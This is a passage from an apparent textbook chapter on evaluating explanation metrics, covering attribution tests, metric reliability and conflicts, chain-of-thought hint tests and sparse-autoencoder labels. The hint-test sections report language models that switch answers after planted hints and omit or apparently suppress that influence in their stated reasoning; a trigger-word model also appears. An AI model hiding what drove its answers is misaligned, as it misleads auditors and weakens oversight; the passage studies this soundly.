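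| Attribution | Deletion, mean output (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 (correct) | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9, 2, 1 (first value too large) | 1.33 | 0.98 | 8.33 |
| 1, 2, 4 (order reversed) | 3.33 | −0.93 | 6.00 |

All three metrics detect the reversed order. The deletion test does not detect the exaggerated value, because it uses only the order of the features, and the correlation barely detects it. Infidelity detects both errors but rates the exaggerated value as worse than the reversed order. Someone who wants to know only which feature matters most would therefore choose the wrong one of the two damaged attributions if they relied on infidelity. A test like this takes a few minutes and shows what kinds of error a metric can detect.

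A single number can summarize a metric's results on many pairs of good and bad explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses diagnosticity, the share of pairs in which the metric scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one. Random guessing would average 0.5. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error for guessing is 0.05, so a diagnosticity of 0.55 would not be convincing evidence that a metric works.

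### XAI-Units

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection of known-answer tests, named after the unit tests in software engineering that each check one small piece of behaviour. It includes neural networks with parameters set by hand, each paired with artificial data. For example, one network computes a weighted sum, and another has a feature that can cancel the effect of a second feature. The collection also includes image and text tests that use trained models.

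XAI-Units mainly evaluates explanation methods, but it can also be used to test metrics. An evaluator can use a metric to score several attributions for the same network, including the correct one, and compare the resulting ranking with the attributions' true errors.

The researchers tested seven methods on the handmade networks and on ordinary networks trained to do the same tasks. The table shows the mean squared error for three of the methods, so lower is better.

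| Behaviour | Network | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Handmade | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Trained | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Features that cancel each other | Handmade | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| | Trained | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.253 |
| Features that interact | Handmade | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| | Trained | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.104 |

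All three did well on the weighted sum, so their mistakes come from more complicated behaviour. Integrated Gradients had trouble with features that cancel each other in the handmade network. Lee and colleagues think this is because the cancellation sets the gradients inside the network to zero, so no importance reaches either feature.

The tests also uncovered a programming problem. In one handmade network, some features had no effect on the prediction, so DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity with its activity for a reference input, should have given them no importance. The version in the popular library Captum had an average error of 62.9. When the researchers applied the method to the network's raw outputs and normalised the result as the original DeepLIFT paper recommends, the error fell to zero. A user who didn't know the correct answer could easily have blamed the error on DeepLIFT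 itself.

In the text test, the researchers trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The trigger word should therefore get most of the credit for the response, and they measured how much each attribution method gave it. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, deleting one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00, Shapley value sampling scored 0.67, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.04.

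### Whose answer is correct

Even in a handmade model, the correct attribution depends on how attribution is defined. Lee and colleagues derived their correct attributions by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. Suppose a model returns 5x when a switch c is 1 and 2x when it is 0, and that both x and c are 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting c to zero lowers it by 3. The Shapley values are 3.5 for x and 1.5 for c.

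Both pairs of numbers describe the model correctly, but a test that treats 5 and 3 as the only right answer would penalise Shapley values. Some of the error of Shapley value sampling on interacting features may therefore come from a difference in definitions rather than a mistake. Similarly, when we test metrics, a deletion test that sets features to zero will probably do well if we derived the correct answers the same way.

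### Whether success carries over to trained models

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on handmade networks may not represent real-world performance, and their results support this concern. With interacting features, Integrated Gradients was perfect on the handmade network and clearly ahead of Shapley value sampling, but it had no lead on the trained network. With cancelling features, Shapley value sampling was well ahead on the handmade network but not on the trained one.

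These comparisons don't show how much of the change is due to the methods. The trained networks had learned their tasks imperfectly, while the correct answers describe the intended task, so a faithful explanation of such a network would show some error. It is difficult to use a naturally trained model and still be sure of the right answer.

As a compromise, Fresz and colleagues keep an ordinary trained classifier and construct its inputs. They combine four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, with two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. Positive attributions should fall mostly on the two photographs from that class. A uniform positive attribution would get a precision of 0.5, which is the chance level. This expected answer is only approximate, because the classifier may respond to evidence for the class in a photograph from another class, for example if one photograph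 shows both a sports car and a cat.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* instead edits existing language models so that researchers know which of two written explanations is more faithful. This tests metrics on models much closer to those people use, but if the edit changes the model's answer through a different mechanism than intended, the supposedly faithful explanation will be wrong.

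*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) introduces a test called FaithMATE that doesn't require a correct answer. It optimises a model for one faithfulness metric for written reasoning and checks whether its scores on other metrics also improve. An improvement on only one metric may mean that the model has learned to exploit that metric or that the metrics measure different things. The work finds that current metrics represent different notions of faithfulness, and recommends studying where each one fails instead of searching for a universal score.

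## Comparing explanation methods when scores vary or conflict

A metric that passes the tests in the previous section can still rank two explanation methods differently from one input to the next, and another metric for the same property may reverse the ranking. How much this matters depends on the decision. A bank choosing one method for all its future loan decisions needs to know which method scores best on average. That average is of little help to a loan officer who needs to know whether the explanation for one declined application is right.

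### An average score and a single explanation

Suppose an evaluator scores methods A and B on the same 100 inputs, using a metric where higher is better. A leads by 0.30 on 40 inputs, and B leads by 0.05 on the other 60. A's average is 0.09 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.12, so A is clearly better on average. But on an input picked at random from the 100, B has a 60% chance of scoring higher. A is still the sensible choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid very poor explanations.

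*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) recommends reporting the share of images on which one method beats another, along with a significance test. It compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT explanations over many reference images and so takes much longer to compute. DeepSHAP did better on 60–80% of ImageNet images according to most metrics, but worse on most MNIST images according to almost all metrics.

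An evaluator can judge a single explanation by comparing its score with the scores of, say, 100 uninformative attributions for the same input. If the explanation beats 99 of them, it probably contains some information about how the model treats that input. If it beats only 70, its score is weak evidence of this, even if the method scores well on average.

### How consistently a metric ranks methods

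Tomsett and colleagues drew attention to this difference in 2019. They used a network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They explained the network's outputs for 10,000 test images with plain gradients, gradient×input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They then scored these explanations and those from the edge detector with deletion tests and the single-pixel correlation.

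The researchers borrowed three kinds of reliability from psychological testing, where several raters may give the same person a set of tests. Here each image takes the place of a rater.

| Reliability | Question |
|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does the metric rank the methods in the same order on every image? |
| Inter-method | Do images that score well with one method also score well with the others? |
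| Internal consistency | Do different metrics give similar scores to the same explanations? |

They measured inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings agree as much as random ones would, and negative if they agree less.

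In this example, three metrics rank methods A, B and C on four images. If we measure disagreement by the squared difference between ranks, D<sub>e</sub> is 1.45.

| Metric | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | D<sub>o</sub> | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Y | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Z | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | C, B, A | 1.44 | 0.01 |

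With metric Z, A comes first on three of the four images and has an average rank of 1.5, against 2.25 for both B and C. Alpha is still close to zero because the order on the last image is the reverse of the first. A low alpha means that the ranking on one image is a poor guide to the ranking on another, but one method can still be better on average.

The alphas that Tomsett and colleagues measured were all low. The deletion results below are for 100 removed pixels.

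| Metric | Replacement | Alpha with edge detector | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | Average | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Single-pixel correlation | Random colours | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Deletion, most important first | Average | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Deletion, most important first | Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least important first | Average | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Deletion, least important first | Random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |

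Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often consider raters unreliable if alpha is below 0.65. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) uses a similar scale, on which values below 0.67 are low and values above 0.8 are highly reliable. These limits suit people who judge the same items, but images differ. A method may describe the model well on one image and badly on another, in which case even a perfect metric would have a low alpha. The low values are a good reason not to predict which method will do best on a new image, but the averages are still worth considering because the large number of images made them very precise.

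Alpha also depends on which methods are compared. In one deletion test, adding the edge detector raised alpha from 0.37 to 0.48 because the edge detector ranked low on most images. Including an obviously poor method can therefore make a metric look more reliable.

Fresz and colleagues found higher alphas with the mosaics of four photographs described in the previous section. Alpha was 0.88 when the mosaics combined cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole, but with another network it never reached 0.6. They also point out that an explanation that marks a single pixel could get a perfect score on their metrics without being useful. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the model is trained to make the rankings more consistent. This may help a benchmark, but it doesn't help explain a model already in use.

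Evaluators should compare explanation methods on the same images, because some images tend to get better deletion scores whatever the method. The average correlation between different methods' scores ranged from 0.13 for the single-pixel metric to 0.67 for deletion. Photographs of frogs, for example, generally scored well when the most important pixels were deleted first. A method tested on more frog photographs than another could score better for that reason alone.

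Internal consistency was poor too. For explanations from the same method, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and deletion with the most important pixels first was between 0.00 and 0.34. The two deletion orders had correlations of up to 0.77, but the correlation should be negative if both metrics measure quality, because a large fall in the output is good in one order and bad in the other. The positive value probably means that the model's output falls easily on some images whichever pixels are deleted.

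### How often metrics of the same property conflict

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three metrics on five tabular datasets. They tested 12 candidates, made up of three explanation methods with four kinds of reference value each, and added random explanations as a control. The first metric, prediction gap on important features (PGI), is computed here by adding noise to the top k features. The second resembles a deletion test but tracks the model's overall performance instead of a single output. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of a method's explanations with those of the other methods.

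The researchers concluded that there was little consensus, but most of the conflict in their lists of the three best explanations involves one metric. The first two metrics had the same top three, in the same order, on all five datasets, while bottleneck distance never ranked the same explanation first as they did. As the researchers acknowledge, bottleneck distance measures similarity, not faithfulness, so it would rank a good explanation low if most of the others were poor. The conflict at the top of these rankings therefore comes from a metric that is a weak measure of faithfulness at best.

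The first two metrics disagreed further down the rankings, and PGI was sensitive to its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, one reference value came first when k was at most 11 features, another when k was 12 to 41, and a third when k was larger.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger benchmark, LATEC, with 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets of images, 3D volumes and point clouds. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness. The table summarises four methods' ranks on these 11 metrics for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. LRP Attention combines LRP with the attention weights inside a transformer. Occlusion covers each patch of the image in turn and records the change in the output.

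| Method | Best rank | Worst rank | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1 | 12 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| LRP Attention | 1 | 17 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 16 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8 | 17 | 14.3 | 2.7 |

The ranks of LRP Attention and Occlusion varied across metrics at least as much as ranks picked at random, which would have a standard deviation of 4.9. LRP Attention came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Kernel SHAP's ranks on images were poor and varied much less.

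Klein and colleagues also tested whether the spread of a method's ranks was significantly smaller than expected by chance. It was in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion and three other methods, but in a large majority for Kernel SHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients. Metrics may agree on the first four methods in more than 27% of cases, because a test based on 11 ranks or fewer can easily miss moderate agreement.

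Scores can conflict because some metrics work in the same way as some explanation methods. Occlusion ranked 3rd on a metric that removes whole patches and 16th on Pixel-Flipping, which removes individual pixels. Klein and colleagues think patch-based metrics favour Occlusion because it cannot distinguish between pixels within a patch.

A comparison on tabular data shows the same problem more clearly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation to three types of model on 32 datasets. The table shows four of its five metrics for models with an F1 score of 70–75%, the largest group, on inputs that every model classified correctly. Lower is better in every row.

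| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | −0.196 | −0.450 | −0.905 |
| Selectivity | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

The first two metrics both measure faithfulness. Faithfulness Estimate separates the methods sharply, but Selectivity, a deletion test, hardly separates them. Faithfulness Estimate correlates the attributions with the change in the output when features are replaced. Feature Ablation uses that same change as its attribution, so its near-perfect score on this metric comes mostly from the overlap, as Pereira and colleagues recognise.

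Metrics sometimes agree. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on scanned documents using 17 metrics, and five of the faithfulness metrics produced strongly correlated rankings. Two others, Monotonicity and Infidelity, correlated with none of those five. Monotonicity was almost always 0 because it counts even slight noise in the curve as a failure, and Infidelity gave nearly all methods the same score. The researchers considered both unsuitable for this task. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, but the metrics used the same replacement values as the explanation methods, which may have helped it.

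### What to do about a conflict

Many conflicts have a simple cause, so it helps to look for one first. In their tables, Pereira and colleagues reversed the sign of Faithfulness Estimate to make lower values better, so a reader who picks the highest number would choose the worst method. Elsewhere in their results, LIME's average sensitivity is 0.181 but its max-sensitivity is 0.172. An average can't exceed the maximum of the same changes, so the two metrics probably used different perturbations or scaling. Repeating a deletion test with another replacement value is also useful, because Picard and colleagues found that this can change the ranking. It also helps to check whether a metric returns nearly the same score for everything.

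If the metrics still conflict, they may be testing different claims, which Shanklin and colleagues consider the usual reason for conflict. The evaluator can then give priority to the metric that matches the intended use, but should still report the others. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend using several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree.

Evaluators should also report rankings separately for each dataset, because pooling results can hide a reversal like the one between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings could differ greatly between models, datasets and evaluation procedures, but were very consistent between checkpoints (copies of a model saved during one training run). A developer may therefore be able to keep an earlier ranking after training the same model for longer, but should repeat the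 comparison after switching to a different model.

Klein and colleagues are more optimistic and report that rankings usually carry over between datasets of the same kind. But they compared ranks averaged over several metrics, which can stay the same while the rankings on individual metrics change. Their general recommendation to start with Expected Gradients also has limits. They describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness, but its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle.

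An evaluator should next ask how large the differences are. For two methods, the confidence interval for paired differences described in the previous section is enough. Comparing 13 methods involves 78 pairs, and if all the methods were equally good, about four pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level. Saifullah and colleagues therefore first tested whether any of the methods differed, then compared pairs with a correction for the number of comparisons. Many methods far apart in the rankings were statistically indistinguishable.

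These intervals cover only variation between inputs. To claim that a method is better on new datasets, we need to know how much the difference varies between datasets, and eight datasets are a small sample however many images they contain.

If the order of the methods changes across reasonable settings, or the interval for the difference in their scores includes zero, the evaluator should not name a winner. The evaluator could instead report, for example, that A and B beat C with all six settings, but that the order of A and B depended on the replacement value. This is enough to reject C. The user can reasonably choose between A and B on other grounds, such as computing time, but the result doesn't show that they are equally good, since a larger test might separate them.

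### Averaging metrics into one number

Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for composite scores in the literature, but no consensus on how to combine metrics. Averaging raw scores to resolve a conflict is especially hard because their scales differ. In the results of Pereira and colleagues, one max-sensitivity value for Feature Ablation was 72.6, which would dominate an average with any metric that only ranges from 0 to 1.

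Averaging ranks avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the weights. In the table from Pereira and colleagues, LIME ranks third on Faithfulness Estimate, second on average sensitivity and first on max-sensitivity. Kernel SHAP ranks second on Faithfulness Estimate and third on the other two. If faithfulness counts for half and the two sensitivity metrics, which measure robustness, share the other half, LIME is ahead with an average rank of 2.25 to Kernel SHAP's 2.5. Kernel SHAP is ahead if faithfulness counts for more than 60%.

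The ranking of LIME and Kernel SHAP also depends on whether Feature Ablation is included. Without it, Kernel SHAP ranks above LIME once faithfulness has a weight of more than 50%. At a weight of 55%, adding Feature Ablation to the comparison moves LIME above Kernel SHAP, even though neither method's scores change.

*An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) points out that leaving out the weights amounts to weighting everything equally. Including several similar metrics also gives extra weight to whatever they have in common. Pixel-Flipping, insertion and deletion tended to produce similar rankings in LATEC, so an average over its 11 faithfulness metrics counts much the same test three times. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) looks for such redundant metrics so that evaluators can use fewer.

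An average can hide a faulty metric as well. Expected Gradients ranked last of 17 on all three of LATEC's complexity metrics for images, which would lower any composite score that included them. Klein and colleagues distrust these metrics because they treat each pixel separately, and so score GradCAM's compact regions worse than scattered pixels, which most people would find harder to read. The three metrics agreed almost perfectly, so checking for agreement would not have revealed the problem.

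Weights are easier to defend when the evaluator derives them from the intended use before seeing the scores. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) derives its weights from how the EU's AI Act treats each property, for example as mandatory or optional. It combines the property scores into a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each explanation method and article of the Act. The reason for the weights therefore doesn't depend on which method scores best. Justifying the weights this way doesn't show that the property scores are valid, and a weighted sum may still let good results on optional properties offset a failure on a mandatory one.

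*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) instead uses weights to combine the explanations themselves, balancing complexity, faithfulness and stability. It reports good results on these same three properties. The results show that the procedure achieves its intended balance, but not that this balance suits a particular user.

When one property is essential, setting a minimum for it is usually better than giving it a weight. For example, an evaluator could reject every method that fails to beat random attributions on faithfulness, then choose the simplest of the remaining explanations. This prevents an explanation unrelated to the model from being chosen just because it is simple.

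## Scores for explanations of language models

Most of the scores described so far measure the quality of attributions. People who work with large language models often use two other kinds of explanation. One is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought. The other is a set of short labels, such as "names of rivers", for patterns of activity inside the model. Both are easy to read, but that is no evidence that they are correct. Metrics for these explanations also tend to use a second language model as a judge, and the judge's instructions are one more setting that can change the score.

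### The hint test

Written reasoning can look sound without mentioning what determined the answer. The hint test checks for this by planting a cause that the evaluator knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
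4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cases where the explanation mentions the planted hint, out of those where the hint changed the model's answer. Planting the hint partly makes up for the usual lack of ground truth, because the evaluator knows one thing that a complete explanation should include. The test can't show whether the rest of the reasoning is correct.

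Some of the switches will be coincidences, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. With four options, a model that switches at random will switch to the hinted one a third of the time. If a model switched to the other two options 100 times, we would expect about 50 accidental switches to the hinted option. Reasoning that leaves out the hint in those 50 cases is not unfaithful.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

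The result depended on which text Young searched for mentions of the hint. Many of these models produce long reasoning and then a shorter answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answer texts. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the answer gets a much less complete explanation than the higher figure suggests.

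### One set of responses, three faithfulness rates

A person or a program has to decide whether a text acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer.

| Classifier | How it decides | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | Looks for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
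| Pipeline | Runs the pattern search, then takes a majority vote of three language models on texts without a match | 82.6% |
| Sonnet judge | Asks Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and from 68.8% to 70.6% for the Sonnet judge. Both intervals are narrow because there are so many cases, but they don't overlap, so a reader who saw only one would greatly underestimate the uncertainty. For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline gave 94.8% and the Sonnet judge 74.8%, compared with 39% in the 2025 study. That study used a different prompt and version of the model, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the classifier.

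The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. The table shows five of the 12.

| Model | Cases | Pipeline | Rank | Sonnet judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 98.9% | 1 | 68.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 97.6% | 2 | 89.9% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 94.7% | 5 | 84.9% | 2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 71.9% | 9 | 81.0% | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 37.1% | 12 | 39.7% | 12 |

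The two rankings of all 12 models had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last with either classifier, so a developer could reasonably reject it if this property is essential. Whether Qwen3.5-27B ranks as the most faithful depends entirely on the pipeline.

There is another reason for caution about these rankings. Each model's rate covers only the cases in which that model switched its answer, so the models are not compared on the same questions or the same mix of hints. The mix matters because the rates differ greatly between types of hint:

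| Type of hint | What points to the answer | Pipeline | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The opinion of a person, such as a professor | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | An answer the model supposedly gave earlier | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unethical | Information the model should not have | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader | Information about how the answer will be graded | 80.6% | 77.7% |

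A model that switched mostly after sycophancy hints would get a low overall rate from the Sonnet judge, even if it was no worse than the others on any type of hint. Comparing the rates for each type separately would be fairer.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two classifiers can agree often just because both say "faithful" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

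Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of cases on which they agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each kept its overall rate but decided independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. These are the counts for the 2,034 sycophancy cases:

| | Sonnet judge: faithful | Sonnet judge: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
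| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

The classifiers agree on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 cases, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.565. The pipeline says "faithful" in 97.2% of cases and the Sonnet judge in 53.9%. Chance agreement is therefore

0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537

and kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06. On the scale that Young uses, values up to 0.20 mean slight agreement, and values from 0.41 to 0.60 mean moderate agreement. Grader hints reached 0.42, the highest of the five types.

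Nearly all the disagreement behind the kappa of 0.06 comes from the Sonnet judge's higher standard. Given how often each classifier labels texts "faithful", kappa could not have been higher than 0.064. By chance, the Sonnet judge would have accepted about 30 of the 56 texts that the pipeline rejected, but it accepted only 2.

Consistency hints had a higher kappa, 0.11, but the maximum possible was 0.40. The Sonnet judge accepted 25% of the texts that the pipeline rejected and 40% of those that the pipeline accepted. A difference in thresholds can't explain this, so the judge and the pipeline must often disagree about which texts are better. The full table of counts takes up little more space than kappa and is much more informative.

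### Mention and dependence

Young thinks the classifiers measure two different things. The pattern search checks whether the hint appears somewhere in the reasoning, while the Sonnet judge checks whether the text treats the hint as a reason for the answer.

In a typical sycophancy case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and concludes that the answer is also B. The pattern search labels this text "faithful" because it mentions the professor, but the Sonnet judge labels it "unfaithful" because it attributes the answer to the analysis.

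Young considers both readings defensible, and the choice should depend on what the score has to show. Someone who screens thousands of responses for improper hints may only need a mention of the hint, which is enough to prompt a closer look. But a mention isn't enough for someone who wants to know why the model chose B. The model gave a different answer before it saw the hint, so a text that presents B as the result of independent analysis is probably misleading, even though it mentions the professor.

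The Sonnet judge can also be more lenient than pattern matching. In one metadata case, the reasoning included the claim that an answer fitted the "expected format". No pattern matched, but the Sonnet judge counted this as an implicit reference to the hint. That seems generous, since a reader who didn't already know about the hint probably wouldn't learn of it from those words.

Examples like this suggest that different definitions don't explain the whole gap. Some of it may be ordinary error, which Young had no human labels to check. An evaluator could find out by labeling about a hundred of the disputed cases by hand. A second automatic classifier is cheap compared with running the models. The Sonnet judge cost $48.99 for all 10,276 cases.

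### Whether reasoning can be faithful without the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of small operations, so any readable account has to leave most of them out.

They first ran the test on three models with three to eight billion parameters, and it counted at least 80% of the cases as unfaithful in every setting. Then they scored those cases with two other metrics. One, Filler Tokens, replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes, because the answer then depended on the reasoning. It counted more than 20% of the cases as faithful in many settings, and 60% in one. The other metric makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and counts the reasoning as faithful if unlearning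 any step changes the answer. For the smallest model, it counted at least half of the cases it could handle as faithful.

However, passing these metrics doesn't mean the hint test was wrong. Suppose a hint leads a model to write an argument for B, and the model then answers B because of that argument. Removing the argument changes the answer, so the reasoning passes Filler Tokens, but a reader still doesn't learn about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning, and found evidence that part of the effect went through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. This is a good argument that written reasoning is more than an afterthought, but it won't reassure an auditor looking for undisclosed influences.

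They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. For each question they generated 128 responses, kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer, and counted the c responses among these that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k responses mentions it is then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this rose to nearly 0.9 for the Gemma model at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For hints in metadata, or black squares that marked the answer, it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since more attempts would not help if the model's reasoning were truly unfaithful.

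A model can score about 0.9 even if it mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup> = 0.89. A high faithful@k shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user who reads a single response from this model would still have an 87% chance of seeing no mention of it.

### Labels for internal features

Researchers can also look for an explanation in the model's internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. We usually can't label each number with a single meaning, because each responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think this is because the model has more concepts to represent than numbers, so it represents each concept with its own combination of numbers. This can work if only a few concepts are relevant to any one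 token.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover these combinations. Researchers train it on the activations x of a finished language model, which stays the same. In the standard version, the autoencoder converts x into a much longer list h and then tries to reconstruct x from it:

h = ReLU(W<sub>E</sub>x + b<sub>E</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>D</sub>h + b<sub>D</sub>

The W and b terms are parameters learned in training, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one internal feature, and a column of W<sub>D</sub> gives the direction of that feature, the combination of activations it stands for. Training minimises

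‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second sums the strengths in h, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ controls how hard it pushes.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and there are three possible directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct them perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4 for the first two directions, or with a strength of 5 for the third alone. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours using the third direction alone. If that direction is active mainly in passages about rivers, we can label it as a feature for rivers.

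### How an automated interpretability score works

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of internal features, far too many for people to label by hand. In automated interpretability, a language model writes the labels and also tests them:

1. Run the original model on a large collection of texts and record where an internal feature is active.
2. Show a second language model some of the passages where the feature was most active, and ask it for a short label.
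3. Give a language model the label and other passages, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activity.

There are three common versions of the third step. In simulation, the judge predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. This version takes the most compute. In detection, the judge only identifies which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, the evaluator marks tokens in each passage, and the judge predicts whether these are the tokens on which the feature is active.

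Fuzzing and detection scores are often reported as an AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. Other evaluations use the share of correct predictions, whose chance level depends on how many of the passages activate the feature. If a feature is active in two passages out of ten, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 80% of the time.

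In each version, the score measures whether the label predicts when the feature is active, not whether the feature affects the model's output or whether the model learned it in training.

### Similar scores for trained and random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper they revised in January 2026, applied the idea of model randomisation to these scores. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each model:

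| Version | Change to the model |
|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Re-randomised | Random numbers replace all the parameters, with the same mean and variance as the originals |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but the model keeps the vectors it learned for representing tokens |
| Step 0 | The parameters have their values from before training |
| Noise control | The model is trained, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

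For every autoencoder, they scored the labels of 100 randomly chosen internal features. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits earlier work on a single-layer model, where the scores did separate trained from random parameters.

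So a high score is not enough to show that an internal feature reflects something the model learned. The result may not apply unchanged to today's leading models, which are much larger than the Pythia models. But the gap narrowed as the Pythia models got larger, so there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size.

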